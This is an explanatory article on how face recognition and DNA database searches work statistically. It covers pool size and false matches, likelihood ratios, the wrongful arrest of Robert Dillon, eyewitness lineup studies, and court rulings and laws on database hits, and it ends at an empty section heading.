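A search starts with a probe image, which shows the unknown person and is often a still from a security camera. Software finds the face, adjusts it to a standard size and position, and feeds it to a neural network, which produces a template, a list of numbers describing the face. The networks tested in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) turn a picture of 112 by 112 pixels into 512 numbers. Developers train a network until its lists tend to be similar for photographs of the same person and dissimilar for photographs of different people.

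The operator has already made a template for every photograph in the pool. The computer compares the probe's template with each of them and calculates a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine similarity, which treats two templates *a* and *b* as arrows and measures the angle between them:

*similarity* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Two arrows score 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The computer sorts the faces in the pool by score and returns the highest-scoring ones, which may be a single face or several hundred.

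Some systems convert the score to a percentage, which makes it look like the probability that the two images show the same person. But the score is calculated from the two images alone, and that probability also depends on how many other people the computer compared, how likely the source is to be in the database, and where the candidate was on the day of the crime. Scores from different algorithms are also not comparable, according to *Annex 17* of a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

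An operator can set a threshold, a minimum score that a candidate must reach, so that a search can return no candidates. NIST's *FRVT 1N report* (2021) uses "identification" for searches with a threshold and "investigation" for searches without one, in which a person reviews the top candidates. Without a threshold, a search for someone who is not in the database returns only wrong people.

### Larger pools contain better lookalikes

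Let *f* be the false match rate, the chance that a photograph of a different person scores above the threshold. If the source is not enrolled and the pool holds *N* people, the expected number of false matches is *fN*. The chance that one person stays below the threshold is 1 − *f*, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − *f*)^*N*, so:

*chance of at least one false match* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

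With a false match rate of one in a million, the results are:

| People in the pool | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

The formula assumes that everyone in the pool is equally likely to match falsely and that the comparisons are independent. Real faces don't fit these assumptions well, because people of the same sex, age and ancestry look more alike. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that doubling the number of men in a pool makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women. The number of enrolled people in the source's own demographic group is therefore the pool size that matters most.

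A search without a threshold has a similar problem. As the pool grows, the best score among the wrong people tends to rise, because a larger pool contains closer lookalikes. NIST observed this in pools of 1.6 million and 12 million people. The source's score does not rise with the size of the pool, so the best lookalike's score tends to get closer to it.

### What NIST's tests measure

NIST regularly tests algorithms from companies worldwide and reports two error rates for searches with a threshold. The miss rate, which NIST calls the false negative identification rate, is the share of searches for an enrolled person that fail to return that person. The false alarm rate, or false positive identification rate, is the share of searches for someone who is not enrolled that return any candidate. To compare algorithms, NIST sets the threshold so that 3 in every 1,000 such searches produce a false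 alarm, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*, and then ranks the algorithms by their miss rates.

A false alarm rate describes a whole search, so it already accounts for the size of the pool. For a search of 12 million people to have a false alarm rate of 3 in 1,000, the false match rate for a single comparison has to be about one in 4 billion.

The best algorithms meet this standard and still miss very few people. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that an algorithm from the French company Idemia identified people correctly 99.88% of the time in a 2023 test with 12 million faces. The following year, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people while raising false alarms in one search in 1,000, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art*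 (2024). IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its newest algorithm had come first in most of NIST's scenarios, including the search of 12 million people, but it gave only rankings, not error rates.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautions that these results come mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Security cameras produce much worse pictures. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems that are nearly perfect on good photographs can raise false alarms in more than 20% of searches when the images are poor.

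Suppose police run 1,000 searches and the source is enrolled in the database for 100 of them. Even if the algorithm finds every enrolled source from poor images, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Type of search | Correct top candidates | Wrong top candidates | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good image, false alarm rate 0.3% | 100 | 3 | 97% |
| Poor image, false alarm rate 20% | at most 100 | 180 | at most 36% |
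| Any image, no threshold | at most 100 | at least 900 | at most 10% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 99.88% accuracy for the algorithm used in all three rows. In the last row, the 10% limit comes entirely from the base rate, the share of searches in which the source is enrolled.

### Weighing every candidate

The table gives averages over many searches. For one particular list of candidates, we can do better by using all the scores. Slooten and Meester derived a suitable formula while studying DNA searches for relatives of an unknown source, where the results are also a matter of degree. Adapted to faces, it gives the probability that candidate *i* is the source:

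P(*i* is the source | all the scores) = *r*ᵢ*π*ᵢ / (Σ *r*ₖ*π*ₖ + *π*₀)

Here *r*ᵢ is the likelihood ratio for candidate *i*'s score. A researcher would estimate it by comparing how often two photographs of the same person get such a score with how often photographs of different people do, using images of similar quality. The term *π*ᵢ is the prior probability that candidate *i* is the source, and *π*₀ is the prior probability that the source is not enrolled. The sum Σ runs over everyone in the pool.

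Each candidate's weight is their likelihood ratio multiplied by their prior probability. The possibility that the source is not in the database is weighted the same way, with a ratio of 1 because every score would then come from comparing different people. A candidate's probability is their weight divided by the total of all the weights. In the burglary example, where an exact DNA match has a ratio of 1/*p* for the person who matches and 0 for everyone else, this formula gives the same 10% as before.

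Suppose a pool contains a million people, all equally likely beforehand to be the source. The top candidate has a likelihood ratio of 1,000,000 and the second has 200,000. The ratios of the other 999,998 people add up to 800,000, or less than 1 each on average. Each person's prior is the chance that the source is enrolled, divided by a million. That is 0.0000005 if the chance is 50% and 0.0000001 if it is 10%.

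| Who is the source? | Weight (50% enrolled) | Probability | Weight (10% enrolled) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top candidate | 0.5 | 33% | 0.1 | 9% |
| The second candidate | 0.1 | 7% | 0.02 | 2% |
| Someone else in the pool | 0.4 | 27% | 0.08 | 7% |
| Someone not enrolled | 0.5 | 33% | 0.9 | 82% |

The image, scores and ranking are the same in both cases. Only the chance that the source is enrolled differs, and this difference lowers the probability that the top candidate is the source from 33% to 9%.

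A match with a likelihood ratio of a million could easily be a coincidence if it came from a search of a million people. A ratio of at least a million is at least a million times more likely to occur in a comparison with the source than in a comparison with someone else. Since the probability for the source can't exceed 100%, the probability for anyone else is at most one in a million. A search of a million people could therefore produce, on average, up to one such result by chance.

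### What happens if only the best score is reported

If a detective hears only about the top candidate, the evidence is that the highest of *N* scores was *s*. Let *g*(*s*) be the probability of that score for two images of the same person, *h*(*s*) its probability for images of different people, and *H*(*s*) the probability that a different person scores below *s*.

If the source is enrolled and ranks first, the source scored *s* and the other *N* − 1 people scored lower, which has probability *g*(*s*)*H*(*s*)^(*N* − 1). If the source is not enrolled, any one of the *N* people could have produced the top score, so the probability is *N* × *h*(*s*)*H*(*s*)^(*N* − 1). Dividing the first by the second gives:

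*likelihood ratio for "enrolled and ranked first" against "not enrolled"* = *g*(*s*) / (*N* × *h*(*s*)) = *r*/*N*

This is the division by *N* that the 1996 committee wanted for DNA, and it is correct when the question is the same. In the example, *r* and *N* are both a million, so the ratio is 1. If the source has a 50% chance of being enrolled, the top candidate and someone outside the pool are equally likely to be the source, which matches their weights of 0.5 each in the table.

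As with DNA, the detective must combine this ratio with the prior odds that the source is enrolled, not with the prior odds for one man. Even then, the best score doesn't show how close the other candidates came. If the second candidate's ratio had also been a million, the top candidate's chance would fall from 33% to 26%. If nobody else in the pool had resembled the image at all, it would rise only to 50%, because the source might still be someone who is not enrolled.

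### Can software tell whether the source is enrolled?

Because so much depends on whether the person in the image is enrolled in the database, researchers have looked for signs of enrolment in the search results. A high score is an obvious sign, but enrolled people get lower scores when the image is blurred, so a threshold that suits good photographs will reject nearly everyone in bad ones.

Bhatta and colleagues judge whether the person being searched for is in the database by checking where the top candidate's other photographs rank. A stranger may come first because of one chance likeness, such as the same beard, expression or lighting, and the stranger's other photographs will probably rank much lower. If the top candidate is the right person, the other photographs should rank near the top too. The researchers trained a small neural network to make this judgement from the ranks of three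 of those photographs.

In tests on mugshots of African-American men, this network was right 97.7% of the time, against 71.4% for a score threshold. That comparison probably overstates the network's advantage, because Bhatta and colleagues set a very strict threshold. Pangelinan and colleagues, using similar mugshots and balancing the two kinds of error, found that a threshold could be right more than 99% of the time. The advantage is more convincing for low-resolution images, where the network was still right 93.3% of the time. However, it needs several photographs of each person, and the researchers trained a separate version for each demographic group and each type of image damage.

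Pangelinan and colleagues, writing in July 2026, tried a method that needs only one photograph per person. They ran each search with ten face-matching networks and judged the person in the search photo to be in the database only if all ten ranked the same person first. The idea is that different networks should agree on the right person but be misled by different lookalikes. They compared this method with two thresholds in 36 scenarios, combining nine pools with four levels of image quality. They fixed one threshold in advance using good photographs. They reset the other for every scenario using the correct answers, which is impossible in a real investigation but shows the best that any threshold could achieve.

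These results are for a pool of 12,926 men with one photograph each. In the poor images, the eyes are only about five pixels apart.

| Method | Good images: enrolled sources accepted | Good images: absent sources rejected | Poor images: enrolled sources accepted | Poor images: absent sources rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 98.9% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Ideal threshold | 99.6% | 99.5% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
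| Agreement among ten networks | 99.9% | 94.3% | 27.7% | 98.1% |

On good images, the fixed and ideal thresholds both did slightly better overall than agreement. On poor images, the fixed threshold rejected almost everyone, including the people it should have found. Agreement was about as accurate overall as the ideal threshold on these images and made far fewer of the mistakes that could lead to a wrongful arrest, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the enrolled sources.

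When the ten networks agreed on poor images, they named the right person at least 97% of the time. But that figure must cover only searches where the source was enrolled, because the networks also agreed in about 2% of searches where the source was absent. If the source were enrolled in 100 of 1,000 searches, the networks would agree in about 28 of those and about 17 of the other 900. The person they agreed on would then be the source only about 60% of the time. That is far from proof, but much better than a search without any check, which could name the source at most 10% of the time.

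The pools were also small, with at most 51,704 images. Pangelinan and colleagues warn that a larger pool gives the networks more chances to agree on the same lookalike. Their ten networks shared a design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. All the images were mugshots of Black men with artificial blur or reduced resolution. It is unknown whether agreement would work as well with real camera footage and millions of faces. Pangelinan and colleagues know of no standard method for deciding whether the person being searched for is in the database, and say that some systems in use may not check at all.

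### The arrest of Robert Dillon

A case from Florida shows how a similarity score can lead to an arrest. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supports Robert Dillon's lawsuit against the city of Jacksonville Beach, two officers and the sheriff of Jacksonville. The details here come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed that July. A complaint gives one side's account, and some allegations in this one are made "upon information and belief", meaning that the lawyers believe them but may not yet be able to prove them.

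Late on November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next day a police officer used a phone to photograph a computer screen showing the security footage. According to the complaint, the man's face in those pictures was blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The restaurant's manager told police that the man was a regular customer.

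The lead investigator sent pictures of the man to nearby agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search. The investigator wrote in their notes that the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". Dillon, a commercial crab fisherman, lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, and says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach.

The sergeant's office had access to FACES, a face recognition system run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office. In 2022, FACES held more than 38.5 million images, including mugshots and driver's licence photographs. The amended complaint does not identify the system used for this search, but Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas sheriff among defendants in lawsuit over wrongful AI identification* reports that the original complaint named FACES. Even at a false match rate of one in a million per image, a search of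 that many images would return about 38 false matches on average, some perhaps showing the same person.

Dillon's lawyers allege that the sergeant did not tell the investigator how many candidates the search had returned, what the others had scored, or that the poor image made the result less reliable. They also allege that his email included no warning that the result was only a lead. Without those facts, the investigator could not judge what 93% meant, and the word "match" made it easy to read the score as a 93% chance that Dillon was the man.

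The investigator did know that the man was a regular customer and that Dillon lived 300 miles away, which matters a great deal to the prior. The earlier example had a million people and a 50% chance that the source is enrolled. If living so far away made the top candidate a hundredth as likely as the average person in the pool to be the source, his weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.005, and his chance of being the source from 33% to about 0.5%. The second candidate would then be twenty times as likely to be the source, despite a lower score.

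According to the complaint, the investigator phoned Dillon the day the result arrived. Dillon denied everything and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The investigator replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. In January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photographs, one at a time and then together. She chose Dillon's and wrote that she was 100% sure. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. Two days later, a search of licence plate readers found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident.

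The investigator applied for an arrest warrant on July 31, 2024, and a judge signed it the next day. The application repeated the "93% match" and described the man the manager had chosen as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". It allegedly left out the licence plate search, the phone call, the distance to Dillon's home, the manager's remark about a regular customer and the poor quality of the images. A deputy arrested Dillon at home on August 26, and he spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on October 24.

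Dillon originally also sued the Pinellas sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, who is a defendant in the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) but not in the amended version. In a statement quoted in Good Morning America's *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition*, his office called the claim that it had failed to train officers "patently false". It said that its training makes clear the technology is "an investigative tool only", and added that face recognition results are never "matches". Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports that the office described the arrest as "a people problem", for which only the officers who made the decision were liable. The office also said that its agreement with the Jacksonville Beach police required officers to take training before using the system. The Jacksonville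 Beach police and the Jacksonville sheriff's office told ABC News that they could not comment on the lawsuit.

The Pinellas office is right that a search result cannot identify anyone by itself. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky took a similar view of another arrest in November 2026. But the Jacksonville Beach police already had a written policy calling such results "strictly investigative leads". The policy required the agency to make its own decision about identity but didn't explain what further evidence would be enough. Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably have thought a photo lineup was enough.

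### A witness can make the same mistake

A face search picks out people who look like the culprit, and a witness viewing a lineup is also looking for someone who looks like the culprit. If the search finds an innocent lookalike, the same resemblance may mislead the witness, so the lineup is not a fully separate check even when the witness has not seen the search result.

The other photographs in a lineup can make this worse. Police normally fill a lineup with people who resemble the suspect. If the suspect is a lookalike found by a search, those people may resemble the real culprit less than the suspect does, so an honest witness would naturally choose him. According to the ACLU's complaint, there are 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face recognition results, and in more than half of them a witness chose the wrong person from a photo lineup.

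In July 2026, Argueta and colleagues tested 104 students at the University of Notre Dame to see whether the danger grows with the size of the pool. Each student first learned a man's face by sorting eight photographs into those that showed him and those that did not. After a short break, the student viewed a lineup of six photographs, one at a time, and decided whether the man was among them.

Some lineups contained a new photograph of the man. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the highest-scoring stranger from a pool of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 mugshots. The five other photographs, called fillers, stayed the same. Larger pools produced closer lookalikes, whose average cosine similarity to the man rose from 0.18 to 0.25 and then to 0.41.

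| Source of the lookalike | Chose the lookalike | Chose a filler | Correctly chose nobody | Average confidence in a choice (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images | 8.17% | 32.21% | 59.62% | 5.80 |
| 5,000 images | 8.65% | 34.13% | 57.21% | 5.44 |
| 24,000 images | 20.19% | 42.31% | 37.50% | 6.18 |

Students were more than twice as likely to choose the lookalike from the largest pool as either of the other lookalikes. They chose the lookalikes from the smaller pools only slightly more often than the average filler, but chose the one from the largest pool about 2.4 times as often as the average filler.

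The evidence on confidence is weaker. Argueta and colleagues conclude that larger pools make witnesses surer of their mistakes, but confidence with the largest pool was significantly higher than with the pool of 5,000 and not significantly higher than with the pool of 500. The ratings also include students who chose a filler, so they do not measure confidence in the lookalike alone. Students who made a choice when the right man was present were more confident, averaging 7.46.

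The increase in wrong choices also needs to be confirmed in a larger experiment. The 20.19% is 21 choices in 104 lineups, and those lineups involved only six men, so one or two unusually close lookalikes could have had a large effect. The largest pool came from a later version of the photograph collection, and two of the six men differed from those in the first part of the experiment. Studying photographs at a table is also quite unlike glimpsing a stranger during a crime. But police pools can be more than a thousand times larger than the experiment's largest, and may contain much closer lookalikes.

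A witness's choice is still some evidence. When the right man was in the lineup, students chose him 54.9% of the time. Dividing this by the 8.17% who chose the lookalike from the smallest pool gives a likelihood ratio of about 7. The same calculation for the largest pool gives about 2.7. Applied to the top candidate in the pool of a million, that lower ratio would raise his chance of being the source from 33% to 58%, or from 9% to 21%. The true increase would probably be smaller, because a pool of a million should contain closer lookalikes than a pool of 24,000.

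Treating the witness's choice from a lineup as independent confirmation means applying the ratio for an ordinary innocent suspect to a lookalike. The witness's certainty does not solve this, because an honest witness can also feel more certain when the lookalike resembles the culprit more closely. Indiana now forbids police from holding a lineup when face recognition is their only reason for suspecting someone.

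Trained examiners have similar difficulty choosing a candidate from the list before a lineup. Argueta and colleagues describe an earlier study in which professionals compared a probe with the eight most similar passport photographs from a pool of over a million, and found the right person only about 70% of the time. In another study, better algorithms made the examiners' task harder because the wrong faces on the list were more convincing. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after an examiner looked through 243 candidates from a pool of about 49 million photographs and picked the one ranked ninth.

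Evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face is a better check. Dillon's lawyers believe the man in the McDonald's ordered through the company's app or website, because the footage did not show him ordering at the counter. Such an order could have led police to a name, a phone number or a payment card. Looking like the culprit would not make an innocent man's name any more likely to appear on the order. The lawyers allege that the police never asked for the records.

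## What have courts and lawmakers required after a database hit?

The two leading American rulings on DNA database hits allow the jury to hear the ordinary random match probability. They leave trial judges to decide whether the jury also hears a figure adjusted for the size of the search. The newer rules on face searches mostly concern what police may do with a match, and some require other evidence before a lineup or an arrest. None of the rules described below requires anyone to disclose how many people's records were searched.

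### Three numbers in *United States v. Jenkins*

In June 1999, police in Washington, D.C., found Dennis Dolinger stabbed to death in his basement. They concluded that his attacker had also been injured, and many of the bloodstains came from one unknown person. That blood did not match a man who had used Dolinger's credit card within a day of the murder. The FBI analyzed the blood's DNA at thirteen loci, and Virginia's laboratory compared eight of these with the profiles of the 101,905 offenders in its database. The search led to Raymond Jenkins, and a fresh sample of his blood matched at all thirteen loci.

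Prosecutors wanted to tell the jury how rare the profile was, about 1 in 26 quintillion among African Americans (a quintillion has 18 zeros). They did not object to the jury also hearing the random match probability multiplied by the size of the database, which the court called the "database match probability". Jenkins wanted the jury to hear no number. The D.C. courts applied the *Frye* test to scientific evidence, under which a new method was inadmissible until experts generally accepted it. His lawyers argued that experts were still debating how to treat a cold hit. The trial judge agreed and excluded both the match and the statistics. The judge would have allowed a figure based only on new loci, as the 1992 committee had advised, but the prosecutors found that too conservative and appealed.

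The appeal court reversed the decision in 2005. Chief Judge Washington wrote that the experts disagreed about which question to ask, while nobody disputed the calculations.

| Number | The question, in the court's view | Result for Jenkins |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the profile | How rare is this profile? | 1 in 26 quintillion |
| Database match probability | How likely was a search of this database to produce a match? | about 1 in 255 trillion |
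| Balding and Donnelly's calculation | How likely is it that this man is the source, now that the search has ruled out the others? | depends on the prior odds |

The second result is the first multiplied by 101,905. It slightly understates the chance that the search would produce a coincidental hit, because the search used only eight loci, which made such a hit more likely.

*Frye* applied to scientific methods. Judges decide for themselves which of several sound numbers would help a jury, because that is a question of relevance, meaning whether the evidence makes a disputed fact more or less probable. Jenkins's own expert accepted that a jury might want both of the first two numbers and that a search does not change how rare a profile is. The court called its ruling limited and did not order the trial judge to prefer any of the three numbers.

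The court was right that the formulas were not in dispute. But statisticians had been arguing about which number measures the strength of the evidence against one person, and the court did not answer that question by treating the choice as one of relevance. All three numbers can be relevant, and a juror who combines one of them with the wrong prior odds can still reach a badly wrong conclusion.

According to Midpage's summary of a later appeal, *Jenkins v. United States* (2013), the jury eventually heard random match probabilities from an FBI supervisor who had not done the testing, and none of the analysts who had done it testified. With a profile this rare, a laboratory mistake is a far more plausible cause of a false match than coincidence, so the jury could have learned more from the analysts' testimony than from any choice between 1 in 26 quintillion and 1 in 255 trillion.

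### California follows

Ollie George, a 19-year-old student, was murdered in Sacramento in 1976. About 25 years later, a search of DNA profiles from roughly 184,000 convicted offenders matched Dennis Nelson to semen on her sweater. His jury heard that, in the population group most favourable to him, the profile would occur in 1 in 930 sextillion people (a sextillion has 21 zeros). Nelson argued that this number applies to a person picked at random, whereas the police had picked him because he matched. He said that using it after a search was therefore a new technique and had to pass California's version of the *Frye* test.

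In *People v. Nelson*, decided in June 2008, all seven judges of the California Supreme Court rejected the argument. They adopted the reasoning in *Jenkins* and added that a witness had reported Nelson's car within weeks of the murder and detectives had interviewed him. If DNA testing had existed then, police might have compared his profile directly, and nobody would have objected to the same number. This is Balding and Donnelly's argument that the order of discovery should not matter. Nelson was also an unusual cold hit, because there was already some reason to suspect him.

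The court did not rule out the adjusted figure. Dividing by 184,000 would still have left odds of about 1 in 5 quintillion, and the judges thought the adjustment was unlikely to matter to a jury, but they accepted that it might be useful with a larger database and a more common profile. They gave no opinion on Balding and Donnelly's calculation, which the lower court had criticised as confusing. No match probability could settle the defence's claim that Nelson had had consensual sex with George and that someone else had killed her.

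According to *Searching DNA databases* (Oxford University Press), lawyers still argue over which number to present, and the choice could decide whether the jury convicts.

Both courts also came close to the prosecutor's fallacy. In *Jenkins*, the court wrote that the likelihood that the suspect is the source is "best expressed through the rarity of a particular profile". In *Nelson*, the judges thought that rarity shows "how likely it is that someone other than defendant was the source". Both probabilities also depend on the prior odds, so rarity alone can't establish either. The error makes little difference when the rarity is one in 930 sextillion, unless a close relative or a laboratory mistake is involved, but it can matter a great deal when the rarity is closer to one in a million.

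### What John Puckett's jury heard

Diana Sylvester was raped and murdered in San Francisco in 1972. More than thirty years later, police searched 338,000 DNA profiles and found a match to John Puckett, who had committed two rapes and a sexual assault in the area in 1977. Clarke reports in *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA “Match” Statistics* that the rest of the case against him was his criminal record and his presence in the Bay Area at the time. None of the 28 sets of fingerprints from the scene was his.

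At the trial in January 2008, one prosecution expert gave a random match probability of 1 in 1.1 million. The judge did not let the jury hear the adjusted figure of about 1 in 3. The jurors sent a note asking how Puckett had become a suspect, but the judge refused to answer, and they convicted him.

The 1 in 1.1 million is the chance that one unrelated man would match by coincidence. The 1 in 3 comes from multiplying that chance by 338,000, which gives 0.31, the average number of coincidental matches in a search of that size. The chance of at least one coincidental match is about 26%. Both the 0.31 and the 26% are correct only if the source is not in the database.

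Clarke calls the 1 in 3 figure the chance of "an erroneous match", which makes it sound like the chance that Puckett was innocent. This repeats the prosecutor's fallacy, but in the defendant's favour. Joe Deluca, a juror, said that knowing the figure would have "changed a lot of things", but if he understood it that way, his answer does not show how a correct explanation would have affected him.

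To estimate the chance that Puckett was the source, we need to know who else could have been. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were a million other possible sources, all untested men. On average, 0.9 of them would match. If Puckett was as likely as each of them to be the source before the match, his chance of being the source would be about 52% after it. If his record and his presence in the area made him 50 times as likely as each of them before the match, it would be about 98%. The figures of 1 in 1.1 million and 1 in 3 are the same in both cases.

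The answer to the jurors' question would therefore have been more useful than the 1 in 3 figure. Jurors who don't know about the search may assume that detectives had some other reason to suspect the defendant, and so start from prior odds that are far too high. Judges can have a good reason not to tell jurors about the search, since being in an offender database reveals a criminal record, but Puckett's record was already part of the case.

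The judge also kept out evidence about an earlier suspect, Robert Baker, who had escaped from a mental institution. Police had arrested him for a rape four blocks from Sylvester's home two weeks before her murder. If the DNA figure was sound, this evidence would hardly change the calculation, although leaving it out seems serious. Suppose Baker had been 1,000 times as likely as Puckett to be the source before the test. If Baker was the source, Puckett would still have had only a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching by coincidence, so the probability that Puckett was the source would fall only from 98.2% to 98.1%.

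The sample itself gave more reason to doubt the DNA figure. It had only five and a half usable markers, and an analyst added two and a half more from faint, inconclusive results to reach the minimum for a search. Another prosecution expert put the strength of the same evidence at 1 in 152 billion, about 140,000 times stronger than the figure the jurors relied on. Such a large disagreement between experts for the same side is reason to examine the quality of the sample as closely as the size of the database.

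A better sample would have allowed another test. Clarke describes Raymond Easton, a British man whom police arrested for robbery after a database hit on six markers with a match probability of 1 in 37 million. He lived 170 miles from the robbery and had a strong alibi, and a test of more markers cleared him.

### The 122 pairs in Arizona

Critics of DNA statistics often cite a search of Arizona's offender database, in which 122 pairs among about 65,000 profiles matched at nine of the thirteen standard loci. The chance of a nine-locus match was supposed to be one in billions, so the 122 pairs seemed to show that the quoted probabilities were wrong.

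The search compared every profile with every other, about 2.1 billion pairs in all. Each pair could agree at any nine of the thirteen loci, and there are 715 ways to choose nine. For a rough estimate, suppose that two unrelated people have an 8% chance of agreeing at each locus, independently of the others. The actual chance varies from locus to locus, but 8% is a reasonable value for illustration.

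| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of profiles | 65,000 × 64,999 / 2 | 2.1 billion |
| Ways to choose nine loci out of thirteen | 13! / (9! × 4!) | 715 |
| Chance that a pair agrees at nine particular loci and differs at the other four | 0.08⁹ × 0.92⁴ | about 1 in 10 billion |
| Expected number of pairs | the three results multiplied | about 145 |

So a rare coincidence should turn up more than a hundred times in a search like this. Similarly, two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday, although any particular pair almost certainly does not.

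A criminal investigation compares one profile with 65,000 others, instead of comparing 2.1 billion pairs. If the stain has nine readable loci, the damage has already determined which nine are compared, so the factor of 715 no longer applies either. With the same 8% chance of a match at each locus, the chance of a coincidental match anywhere in the database is then about 1 in 115,000. The chance that at least one pair among the 65,000 people matches at all thirteen loci is only about 1 in 86,000.

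The 122 pairs are therefore compatible with the tiny probabilities that experts quote for a full profile, but they do not confirm them. The expected number of pairs is sensitive to the assumed 8% (7.5% gives 83 pairs), and an offender database contains brothers and other relatives, who agree at more loci than strangers do. A proper check would use the measured frequencies at each locus and allow for relatives. It would still test the tiny probabilities only indirectly, because no database is large enough to measure how often a one-in-a-quintillion event occurs.

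The factor of 715 would apply again if an analyst could choose which loci to count after seeing a suspect's profile. This is a good reason to interpret faint results, like those in Puckett's case, before looking at anyone's profile for comparison.

### A face match as grounds for arrest

Face searches have no agreed equivalent of the random match probability, and the recent court cases involving them are about arrests. In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, accusing him of relying on a face match alone.

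In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss *Osorio v. Kilmer*. According to ID Tech, he took the view that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. Kilmer had argued that he had not violated any clearly established law, a defense that normally protects officials from claims for damages. The judge decided that this protection did not apply at this stage.

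A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether it would amount to a violation of the law. No court has yet found that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Other judges do not have to follow a federal trial court's ruling, though they may find it persuasive. The decision also leaves open how much corroboration would have been enough. That was the difficulty in Robert Dillon's case, where police had a witness's choice from a photo lineup as well as the match.

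According to ID Tech, the judge also saw "good reason" to think the court that issued the warrant would have refused it if Kilmer had given "a full picture" of his reasoning. An officer who reports a match but leaves out how the search worked may therefore face a claim over the omission as well as the arrest.

A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail alleges in a lawsuit that North Dakota police treated a face recognition result as sufficient grounds for arrest (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). In a Nevada lawsuit, the Reno police department's liability may depend on how it trained its officers (Burt, 2026, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*).

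### Indiana's rule on lineups

Indiana police who identify a suspect by a face search may not hold a lineup unless other evidence supports a belief that the suspect committed the crime, under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026). The rule is part of a wider law on eyewitness identification that took effect on July 1, 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). The committee's version of the bill, the Indiana General Assembly's *SB 141* (2025), defined a lineup to include a photo lineup, which followed many of the known false matches.

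According to a February summary by the Indiana Office of Court Services (2025), under the bill a court could exclude an identification if police had broken the lineup procedure. That gives police a reason to follow the procedure even when nobody sues them.

The rule resembles the American Psychological Association's recommendation that police have evidence-based grounds for suspecting someone before putting that person in a lineup. Argueta and colleagues think such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. Their own lineup experiment supports requiring other evidence first.

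Lawmakers elsewhere have focused on decisions made after a match. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 prohibits police from making a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a face search of recorded images. The Act also generally requires two competent people to verify an identification before anyone acts on it, though a lookalike may fool both if they compare the same photographs. EU or national law can exempt police from this requirement.

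### How much other evidence?

The DNA rulings mostly concern the likelihood ratio, because they deal with the numbers that a jury hears. The rules on face searches require police to find evidence beyond the match, and the prior odds are supposed to reflect that evidence. These rules are useful even when nobody can calculate a reliable likelihood ratio for a face. But they set no minimum strength for the additional evidence, and its strength can matter more than whether some exists.

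In the earlier face search of a million people, the top candidate had a 33% chance of being the source if the source was 50% likely to be in the database, and a 9% chance if the source was 10% likely to be in it. Suppose police then find another fact about the candidate, unrelated to his appearance.

| How many times more probable the new fact is if he is the source | Enrolment 50% likely | Enrolment 10% likely |
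|---|---|---|
| No new fact | 33% | 9% |
| 2 times | 50% | 17% |
| 20 times | 91% | 67% |

An officer could describe either a strong fact or a weak one as corroboration. The weak one might be that the suspect owns a jacket in the same common style as the one in the image. If the person in the image was unlikely to be in the database, the suspect would still be more likely innocent than not.

Knowing the size of the pool searched would help a detective or judge see why a match needs corroboration. Yet the American DNA rulings permit a figure that reflects pool size without requiring one, and Indiana's rule depends on whether other evidence exists, regardless of how many faces the computer searched. Argueta and colleagues know of no jurisdiction that changes how police conduct or interpret a lineup according to the size of the pool. The closest thing to a duty to disclose pool size is Judge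 Meredith's remark about a full picture, but no court has yet decided whether that includes the number of people searched.

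## How do lay people interpret match statistics?

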